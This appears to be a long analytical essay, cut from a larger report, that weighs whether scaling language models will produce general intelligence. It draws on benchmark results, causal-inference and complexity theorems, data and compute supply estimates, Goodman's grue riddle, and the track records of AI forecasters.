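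Unlike today's critics of neural networks, a critic of phrase counting could have pointed to a specific limit. A table of five-word sequences can predict a word only from the four words before it. In "The keys that the caretaker left on the hall table are missing", the four words before the verb are "on the hall table", which favour "is". Using longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, and each extra word multiplies that number by 50,000. This limit is a property of the method and, like the strength of steel, doesn't change with size. It doesn't show exactly where the quality of translations would have levelled off, since the system had other parts, but it gave researchers a good reason to look for other methods.

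The successor was worse at some things. Koehn and Knowles trained networks on one kind of text and tested them on another. A network trained on software documentation translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls". The older systems tended to leave unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least tell that something was wrong. The networks also did worse on sentences of more than about 60 tokens.

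Saphra and colleagues don't treat the end of phrase counting as a defeat for scale. Neural networks had served as components of translation systems since 2006, and the idea behind the new design went back to 1997. The change came when graphics chips made such networks practical to train. Attempts to improve phrase counting by adding grammar or meaning left no lasting inventions, and Google's old system was still a phrase lookup table when it was retired. That should discourage critics of scaling who expect the missing ingredient to come from linguistics or logic. But Saphra and colleagues also conclude that "progress is not continuous", and that a new approach can bring a scaling curve with a new slope.

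### What the language models gained besides size

The transformer came out of research on machine translation in 2017, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model the following year. From then until GPT-3 in 2020, the recipe stayed nearly the same while the models grew from 117 million parameters to 175 billion. This is the best case for the strong claim. Since 2022 developers have changed so much at once that a comparison of two successive products can't show which change did the work. Some experiments come closer, because they hold the pretrained network fixed, or nearly so:

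| What changed | Models compared | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly larger and better pretraining | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | MMLU | 44% | 86% |
| Human feedback | GPT-4 before and after it | Multiple-choice exam questions | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with longer reasoning | One DeepSeek network before and after it | AIME | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Tools | GPT-4 Turbo without and with them | SWE-bench | 1.3% | 12.5% |

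The rows use different tests, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The first row also isolates the effect of scale least well, because GPT-4 had better data and training methods as well as more compute.

Training on human feedback hardly changed GPT-4's exam results, but it did change which models people preferred. In 2022 OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-3 with answers from a version trained on human ratings. People preferred the version trained on ratings even when it had only 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. The smaller model was better at doing what the user had asked, although it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

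The third row comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it reported that it had trained a pretrained network further by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. As this training went on, the network wrote longer chains of reasoning, and its score on the AIME math competition more than quadrupled without further pretraining. When DeepSeek let it answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the score rose again, to 86.7%.

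Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, so this result does not show that it has replaced pretraining as the source of progress. In Patel's debate of December 2023, Believer described a model that writes a correct program of several hundred lines once in a hundred attempts. Rewarding that one attempt could raise the rate to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, after which the developer can set longer programs. If the untrained model succeeded only once in a million attempts, the developer would need about a million attempts to get a single reward. DeepSeek also tried this training on a smaller network, with 32 billion parameters, and reached only 47%. The two networks had learned from different text, so size may not explain the whole gap, but a strong pretrained model clearly helps.

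Researchers disagree about what the training adds. In 2025, a team at Tsinghua University reported that models trained this way do better on a single attempt at each problem, but that the original pretrained models solve at least as many problems when given enough attempts. A model that finds a solution 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. On this evidence, the reinforcement learning of the time mainly turned rare successes into regular ones. Patel's Skeptic had made a similar point about earlier training methods, saying that they bring out latent abilities. An increase from 2% to 90% would still make a very large difference to anyone limited to one attempt.

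Tools made a similar difference. SWE-bench tests how well a model repairs real faults in published software, and Patel's Skeptic cited GPT-4's score of 1.7% as proof that language models were terrible at long tasks. The following year, researchers at Princeton raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about tenfold by giving it commands for searching, editing and running files. The low score was partly due to limits on what the model could look at.

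The clearest sign that OpenAI changed its training method is that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and relied mainly on pretraining. It scored 37% on the AIME, a large gain over GPT-4o's 9%, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra compute then brought larger gains when spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but OpenAI didn't have the time or the experimental results to spend a GPT-4.5-sized budget that way. It therefore used a smaller model and put more work into the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with total compute rising again once reinforcement learning had been scaled up to match.

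GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, so a single scaling curve can't pass through both. For the single method, the fit premise has held up well and the continuation premise has not visibly failed. But the economic case for moving further along the curve failed once a cheaper route was available.

### Puzzles that pretraining didn't solve

The strongest evidence that scaling up pretraining was not enough came from ARC (later renamed ARC-AGI-1), a test François Chollet published in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized facts help very little.

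On puzzles about unfamiliar rules, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%. GPT-4 used roughly 30 to 130 times as much training compute as GPT-3, according to estimates Aschenbrenner cites. MMLU scores doubled from 2020 to 2024, so the bridge premise held for questions about what people know but almost failed for the puzzles.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute for its answers. It had been trained on many of the public practice puzzles, which Chollet disclosed along with the result. That may have helped, but earlier models had failed even though the same puzzles were freely available online. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 98% at about half a dollar per puzzle.

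In 2023, the claim that bigger pretraining runs would not solve ARC sounded like the claim that language models would not solve it. The first claim held up for as long as anyone tested it, but the second turned out to be wrong within two years.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests, has since made them harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

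On the same day Astra also scored 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and decides what stays in its memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing long records of play. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. The foundation does not claim in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model has general intelligence.

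The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is hard to reconcile with the view that progress on unfamiliar problems has stalled. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because the models come from different developers, who haven't disclosed how much of the gain came from larger networks, reinforcement learning, or practice on similar games. Only the comparison between the two harnesses holds the network fixed, and there the software around the model accounted for 37 points.

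### One method or several?

By the strict definition used so far, a fixed architecture, training objective and kind of data, language models have gone through several methods since 2018. Pretraining on text is one. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and uses problems with checkable answers, so it is another. Tools and harnesses aren't training at all. The strong claim had a fair trial from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and perhaps to GPT-4.5, and the models it produced fell well short of general intelligence. (It could still be true, since nobody has run the same recipe at a million times the scale.)

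Supporters can object that this definition is too narrow. Every system from GPT-1 to the present is built around a transformer, and developers still improve it by making small changes to its parameters that raise a score. On this broader definition, later techniques are additions to the same method, and that method has made impressive progress, from writing shaky paragraphs to playing unfamiliar games.

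Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a still broader definition. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use computation work best in the end, and cites the deep search that defeated Kasparov as one example. Saphra and colleagues accept this lesson and treat phrase counting as another example. If the method is "using more computation", then chess search, phrase counting and language models are all successes for it, and replacing one with another doesn't count against it.

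Scaling has a better record when "method" is defined more broadly, but the prediction also becomes weaker. If the prediction is that a particular recipe will reach general intelligence when enlarged, a developer can use it to decide what to build, and a large enough model could prove it false. The broader prediction, that some method using a lot of computation will get there, fits almost any future in which machines become intelligent and includes no date or size. Anyone who cites the broad method's record to support the narrow recipe is using two different definitions of "method" in the same argument.

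Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Marcus argued in 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated his call for combining neural networks with symbols, because the models did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code. He was partly right, since code applies explicit rules to variables, as he had wanted. But the network learned when to write the code and what to put in it, and developers achieved this by training language models further. If any system that uses a tool counts as a departure from deep learning, his prediction that deep learning needs something more could hardly have been wrong.

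Kriuk instead counts the people as part of the system. He compares scale to "a very long pier", which extends our reach over the water without crossing it. He argues that people now specify more than they used to, through choices about data, rewards, safety training and evaluation, but he gives no count to support this. Still, all three methods needed people's work to scale up. Thompson designed special circuits, Google built software to spread its tables over many machines, and the language-model developers changed their recipe whenever the returns from the old one fell.

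### Where researchers stand

Few prominent researchers now defend the strong claim. Amodei bases his recent forecasts on AI systems that help design their successors. Sutton, whose essay is popular with supporters of scaling, told Patel in a 2025 interview that language models are the wrong starting point. He argued that they learn to imitate what people would say and have no goal in the world that would let them find out from experience whether they were right.

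Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped start the race for scale, has also changed his position. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with bigger computers. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in September 2026, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That same month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI.

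All of these people except Sutton and Marcus lead companies built around their answers. Amodei's sells language models, while Sutskever's and LeCun's were founded to pursue other research. These leaders may be right, but they aren't neutral experts.

In a wider survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Random error for a sample that size is only about 4 percentage points either way. A bigger worry is that the people who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't.

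The wording doesn't make clear what the 76% were rejecting. Reasoning models had been public for about six months when the results came out. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean pretraining could have been agreeing with Sutskever, but one who included reinforcement learning and tools would have been making a much stronger claim. Either respondent could still have expected new methods to produce AGI soon. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave dates for AGI, but those dates don't show which method they expect to produce it.

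## Is anything known that would stop scale from getting there?

A steel column can't reach the moon because steel is no stronger in a large column than in a small one. Anyone who predicts that language models will fall short of general intelligence needs a comparable fact about them. Researchers have proposed several, but those with proofs apply to narrower methods than developers now use, and those that would rule out scaling altogether are conjectures. Shortages of text, power and money make scaling slow and expensive but not impossible.

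### Watching and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect, sorts causal questions into three levels, which are seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) uses a shop as an example. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but by themselves they can't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would change their behaviour.

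Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). One of their examples has only two variables, whether a patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. Suppose all four combinations are equally common in the records. The table describes two worlds that would both produce those records.

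| What the records show | Would recover with the drug in world A | Would recover with the drug in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, recovered | Yes | Yes |
| Took the drug, didn't recover | No | No |
| Didn't take it, recovered | Yes | Yes |
| Didn't take it, didn't recover | No | Yes |

In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. But if everyone took the drug, half would recover in world A and three quarters in world B. More records would only confirm that each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the patients.

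According to the theorem, this situation is normal. For any system, another produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computation can overcome this, so the limit, like the strength of steel, is the same at every size. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, in a worst-case family of systems, the information missing from even endless observation grows with the square of the number of variables.

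Pearl concluded that a machine that only fits observed data stays on the lowest rung, however sophisticated it is. But the theorem applies only to a learner that just observes and assumes nothing about how the system works. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since people can often infer causes from observations using modest assumptions.

Language models also learn from more than observations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone reads about them instead of doing the experiment. Scientific papers report interventions and their outcomes, as do programmers' accounts of tracking down a bug.

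They tested this with a small network that learned only by imitating an expert. The expert worked with five variables whose causal connections changed in every episode. It set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. The network then ran its own experiments on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It discovered the connection and did nearly as well as possible.

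Lampinen and colleagues also gave a similar task to Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. After four carefully chosen examples, it could find out by experiment that an object's texture mattered, even though only colour or shape had mattered in the examples. It could do this only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The problems were small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. But one working example refutes the claim that training on passive data can never teach a model to investigate causes.

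Newer tests show that models still have trouble working out causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models measurements of imaginary crystals and asked them to predict another crystal's frequency. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 got 92% of its predictions right, but its map of what caused what scored only 0.47, where 1 would mean finding every causal link and inventing none. When it could also experiment, its predictions fell to 80% and its map improved to 0.80. The better predictions came with the worse account of the causes, which illustrates Pearl's point. The result also shows that letting a model experiment helps it identify causes. Many failures came from stopping too soon, with about half of the permitted experiments unused.

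The hardest test so far is *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), which simulates failing systems such as greenhouses and data centres. A model has 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change. *ACED* assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge helps little. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and adequately explained the fault in 43% of cases, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astra's repairs worked 83% of the time when the cause was hidden but one setting could affect it, and 6% of the time when there were two independent causes.

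Gemini did well on a companion test in which the question told it which effect to look for, so its trouble was mostly in choosing what to investigate. Models that happened to try a working repair almost always recommended it. Choosing experiments is a skill, and models differ widely in it, which is not what one would expect if a theorem held them all back. (These models have also had reinforcement learning, so their scores are weaker evidence about pure pretraining than Chinchilla's.)

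Even experiments aren't enough to answer questions on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, which are about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose one drug does nothing, while another saves half of all patients and kills the other half. If half of the untreated patients recover, a trial will give the same result for both drugs. If a patient takes one of these drugs and dies, no trial can show whether that patient would have lived without it. But human scientists can't answer that question either, so this limit doesn't distinguish them from machines.

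Some counterfactual questions have answers that a person can work out. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on short computer programs with a hidden value. The model had to infer the value from what the program did, then say what would have happened with a different input. Reasoning models such as o4-mini got fewer than half of these questions right, though they were nearly perfect when the value was visible. This is a weakness, but nobody has proved that it is permanent.

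### One pass through the network

Another proven limit is on how much a transformer can work out before it writes anything. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping pairs of them. A person can follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer processes them all in parallel, layer by layer, and has the same number of layers however many swaps there are.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if such a network stores its numbers with limited precision, every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that tracking the cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps lies outside this class.

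The limit mostly disappears when the model can write down its steps. After each swap it writes the new order of the cups, and then it needs only that order and the next swap. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens takes it through 96,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer allowed enough written steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

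*Think Fast* (2026) measures how much leading models can do without writing out their reasoning. In one test, a chain of up to 15 rules links changes in fictional substances, such as one becoming active when another becomes toxic. The model has to name the change at the start of the chain that would produce the desired result at the end. A model's failure without written steps is no evidence that it would fail with them.

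### Claims about every method

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, offers a proof of a much broader claim, that no method of learning from data can produce human-like behaviour in a feasible amount of time. In the proof, an engineer has examples of how people behave in various situations and must find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than random guessing would. According to the proof, the time this takes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the situations. The proof relies on a standard assumption that certain problems have no fast general solution.

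If the proof applied to real people, the ladder argument would be unnecessary. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, objects that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of behaviour, so human behaviour could still be one of the easier patterns.

The difference between easy and hard cases can be very large. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and reports whether an even or odd number are on within a secret selection of them. There are about 10^30 possible selections, yet simple algebra finds the right one from little more than 100 examples. If the machine sometimes gives the wrong answer at random, nobody knows a fast way to find the selection. To apply the proof to people, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which requires a precise definition of "human-like".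 They would also have to consider the learning method, since every method learns some patterns more easily than others.

The proof's standard for success is low, and language models already meet it for ordinary text. Guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, while Chinchilla's is about 2. A defender can reply that the proof is about how difficulty grows, so success at any fixed size can't refute it. But then the proof doesn't establish the size at which learning becomes too hard. Papert made the same complaint about a limit that lies "somewhere".

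Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, tries to rule out scaling by listing 23 missing requirements, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world, not only to other symbols. Bakshi argues that these requirements belong to different levels of description, so progress at one level can't carry over to another. That doesn't follow, because lawyers use neurons to think about contract law even though nobody can restate contract law in terms of neurons. To Bakshi's credit, the paper makes five falsifiable predictions and calls its list a map of candidates.

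*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a shorter list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It says language models have made no progress on any of them. This claim is hard to defend for reliability, given how much time horizons have grown.

A better objection is that language models lack continual learning, or learning from experience while in use. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and making the network larger doesn't change that. This fits the zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 got for long-term memory. Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but networks that learn new material tend to lose some of what they learned earlier.

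So far the main substitute is to put new information in the model's input. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute throughout a 167-hour working month would hear about 1.5 million words, or 2 million tokens. Some models already accept about a million tokens at once, or half a month's worth, though they may not use all of them well.

Models can also keep notes. In the failing-systems test, a model carried its findings from one turn to the next mainly through its own notes, and Chen and colleagues found that keeping them mattered for some models. OpenAI's record-keeping software also helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Notes can hold facts and plans, but it isn't clear that they can replace the practice that makes a person better at a job. The lack of continual learning is therefore a serious gap in the fixed recipe, though nobody has shown that a modest change can't close it.

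### A billion words

Language models also need far more text than people do. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take that person more than 200,000 years to hear.

A billion words is about 1.4 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, an infinitely large network trained on that much text would have a loss of 2.7 or 2.8, depending on whose constants one uses. That is worse than the 2.53 of a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The formula assumes that the network is trained on each text once, and 1.4 billion tokens is below the range of the experiments. So people must be learning in some way that the formula doesn't describe.

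Patel's Believer replies that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, which is too little to store much knowledge but might be plenty to encode a good way of learning. If that is the explanation, the shortfall is in the training method, and scaling the method up is an inefficient way to make up for it.

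Skeptic's example is a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system and immediately sees the night sky differently. A model has to see an idea many times in training, and even then may learn it in only one direction. In 2023, models that could name Tom Cruise's mother often couldn't identify her son from her name. They usually could when the fact was in their input, so models can learn faster from their input than from their training data.

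Inefficiency alone doesn't stop a method from working. An aeroplane uses far more energy than a goose and still crosses the Atlantic. Inefficient learning becomes a barrier if the training text runs out, or if general intelligence is defined as learning efficiently, as Chollet proposed.

### Text, power and money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world's usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a network with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training this network would need about 3 × 10^28 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as training GPT-4 did.

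By the replication's constants, that model's loss would be 0.023 above the floor, compared with 0.156 for Chinchilla. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a test of how much text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a person's. A human judge who needs ten times as much text as a perfect judge could identify this model's writing after about 950 tokens. Their target was a paper of 10,000 tokens, and reaching it would take about 700 times as much training text as Epoch AI thinks exists. If the model learns only from human text, the supply premise fails for that target.

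Developers can add model-written text to the training data. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he didn't expect data to be a blocker, partly because there are many ways to generate it. But when a model trains on its own output, any new information about the world comes from checking that output.

Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems. In 10,000 attempts it produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A perfect checker keeps only the 100 right answers for training. A checker that also lets through 1% of the wrong answers adds 99 of them, so about half of the new training data is wrong. This is why generated data has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It is less clear how to make enough good data for history or management. A developer who turns to checked solutions has also changed the kind of data, so success would support the weak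 claim rather than the strong one.

Power and chips allow somewhat more growth than human text does. Another Epoch AI report from 2024 concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. The report expected electricity to run short first, then chips, and thought that a single site might draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one.)

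Estimates based on money give a similar figure. Patel's Believer says that GPT-4 cost about 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue, or roughly $60 million, and that developers could scale it up 10,000-fold for less than 1% of world output. If the price of compute stayed the same, that would cost $600 billion. But spending couldn't keep growing at the recent rate for long after that. Genewein and colleagues put the growth from investment at 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate spending would rise from $600 billion to more than world output in less than six years.

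Once spending levels off, the compute used by a fixed method can grow only as fast as compute gets cheaper. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, going from 2 × 10^29 operations to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^32 would take about 15 years, and reaching her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 would take about 29. The single method could succeed soon if it needs only a little more compute than developers can buy by 2030, but if it needs much more, progress along the curve will slow to a fraction of its recent pace, even if the scaling curve holds.

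## What should be shown before the projection is accepted or rejected?

Nobody has found a limit that rules out reaching general intelligence by scaling, or a law that guarantees it. Both sides therefore have to argue from past results, but any set of past results is consistent with more than one future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman demonstrated this in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue".

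### One record, two predictions

Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* explains that every green emerald people examine before that date is also grue. Those observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the next new one people examine after that date will be blue.

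Existing data can't show whether a scaling curve will continue at the same rate. Suppose every model so far has used less than 10^27 operations, and loss has fallen as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Beyond 10^27, loss might keep falling at that rate, or it might fall only as C^(−0.01). Both curves fit the existing data equally well, but between 10^27 and 10^29 operations, loss would fall by 21% if the rate held and by 4.5% if it slowed.

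By Goodman's argument, the bent curve can't be dismissed just for needing a special number, because which curve needs one depends on the vocabulary. For example, "adjusted compute" could be defined as equal to ordinary compute up to 10^27 and, beyond that point, as growing tenfold only when ordinary compute grows 100,000-fold. Plotted against adjusted compute, the bent curve is a perfect power law with an exponent of −0.05, while the steady curve needs the special number because its exponent changes from −0.05 to −0.25 at 10^27.

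No engineer would use adjusted compute, because an operation beyond 10^27 is the same as one before it, and nobody knows of anything that changes inside a network at that point. But this is background knowledge about computers and can't be read off the graph. Sometimes background knowledge favours the bend instead. A gardener who has seen only green tomatoes on a plant still expects red ones by late summer, and an engineer who knows the strength of steel expects the column to give way at 3.2 kilometres.

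The encyclopedia also compares two inferences of the same form. One piece of copper conducting electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. Copper has a structure that makes it conduct, whereas nothing about the room makes anyone a third son. Projecting the loss of a fixed recipe is more like the copper case, since researchers have at least a partial idea of why loss falls.

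Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in past projections, which he called "entrenched". On this view, we should project "green" rather than "grue" because people have projected it more often, and loss as a function of compute has been becoming entrenched in the same way since 2020. Goodman also required some observed cases in support of a hypothesis, and nobody has yet observed a recipe reaching general intelligence. However, entrenchment describes our habits of projection better than it justifies them, and the article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it doesn't solve the riddle.

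### Eight tests

Since the points can't select the curve, anyone who offers a projection should explain what else they know. A good projection should pass eight tests:

1. *The measured quantity represents the goal.* Otherwise the curve can continue while the goal gets no closer. Developers also have a reason to aim at any public measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions. They also report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard.
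2. *The forecaster has compared rival curves.* Many curves fit the same points, so a single line conceals most of the uncertainty.
3. *The forecast came before the result, and someone checked it.* A model with several adjustable numbers lets a forecaster reach a comfortable answer without meaning to. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that this had happened with Cotra's biological anchors. The reply was that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she had little freedom to choose that number. It is very hard to settle such a dispute afterwards.
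4. *The distance is modest compared with the range observed.* Small errors in the slope or the floor grow with distance, and a longer projection has more room for a break.
5. *A mechanism explains the curve and its limits.* The stiffness of steel explains the column's curve, but only its strength shows where the curve ends.
6. *Someone has costed the resources.* A curve can be correct and still describe machines that nobody can afford. The resources may also depend on the forecast. Gordon Moore called his law of chip progress "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers who didn't keep up with it expected to fall behind.
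7. *The method stays the same.* If it changes, the gains may come from something the curve doesn't include.
8. *The forecaster names in advance a result that would refute the claim.* Without one, a supporter can treat every failure as a sign that the next model needs to be larger.

These tests measure how well the evidence supports a projection, not whether it is true. Ken Thompson's guess about championship chess went well beyond his data and was still very good.

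### A claim about loss and a claim about intelligence

People often cite the same graph to claim both that ten times more compute will lower the loss by a stated amount and that scaling one method will produce general intelligence.

| Test | Lower loss from ten times the compute | General intelligence from one recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss is itself the goal | No agreed measure |
| Rival curves | Several, which can differ by as much as the predicted gain | Few forecasters compare them |
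| Checked forecast | Yes | No success so far |
| Distance | One order of magnitude, after at least eight | Unknown, and 3 to 16 orders beyond GPT-4 on Cotra's anchors |
| Mechanism | Partial | None that gives the location of the goal |
| Cost | Easy to estimate | Estimates reach about 2 × 10^29 operations |
| Fixed method | Yes | Rarely, in the evidence that supporters cite |
| Refuting result | A loss outside the stated margin | Supporters seldom name one |

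The claim about loss does well. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the compute should lower the loss by about 0.05 by the replication's constants and 0.07 by the original ones. OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. Soon after training began, it predicted the final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it reports that the prediction was very accurate. (It published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders have to take its word for the order.)

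Even here the margin of error matters. If a large model's loss varies by chance by about 0.02, as it did in the runs by Kaplan and colleagues, one run could refute a forecast that the loss will fall by 0.2, but it couldn't distinguish a fall of 0.05 from one of 0.07.

The claim about general intelligence fails or barely passes every test. It could still be true, but the curve does little to support it. Supporters could improve the claim by specifying an amount of compute, a benchmark and a date. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2030 a network trained only to predict human-written text, using 2 × 10^29 operations, will score at least 60% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness. Reaching that score wouldn't establish general intelligence, but it would astonish most critics, since GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on the much easier original puzzles. If the network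 fell short, supporters would have to say how much more compute they think the recipe needs.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of general intelligence can't yet have a successful record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures. But many people have made narrower predictions that can now be checked.

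In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, organized a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their forecasts with the results. For the end of June 2022, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely. They were slightly too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether a network can recognize images that an attacker has subtly altered.

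The MATH result came out on the forecasts' target date. A day earlier, the record was below 10%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The jump also had little to do with size, so a projection based on size alone would have missed it. Google's PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical text raised the same network's score to 33.6%, and taking the most common of many answers raised it to 50.3%.

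Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile for MMLU, both close to the middle. He also graded the reasons he had published. He was right that scaling would bring most of the gain on MMLU, but for MATH he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two forecasts are a short record, but checking the reasons behind them helps show whether a forecaster understood the subject or was lucky.

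A larger study began in 2022, when 169 people made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on many kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
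|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. Multiplying the forecast probabilities as if they were independent gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which greatly exaggerates how wrong the forecasts were. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred.

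The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Supporters of projection can fairly cite this, but an algorithm that predicted no change did equally well against the forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The study also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so good short-term forecasters may be no better than others at judging the distant future.

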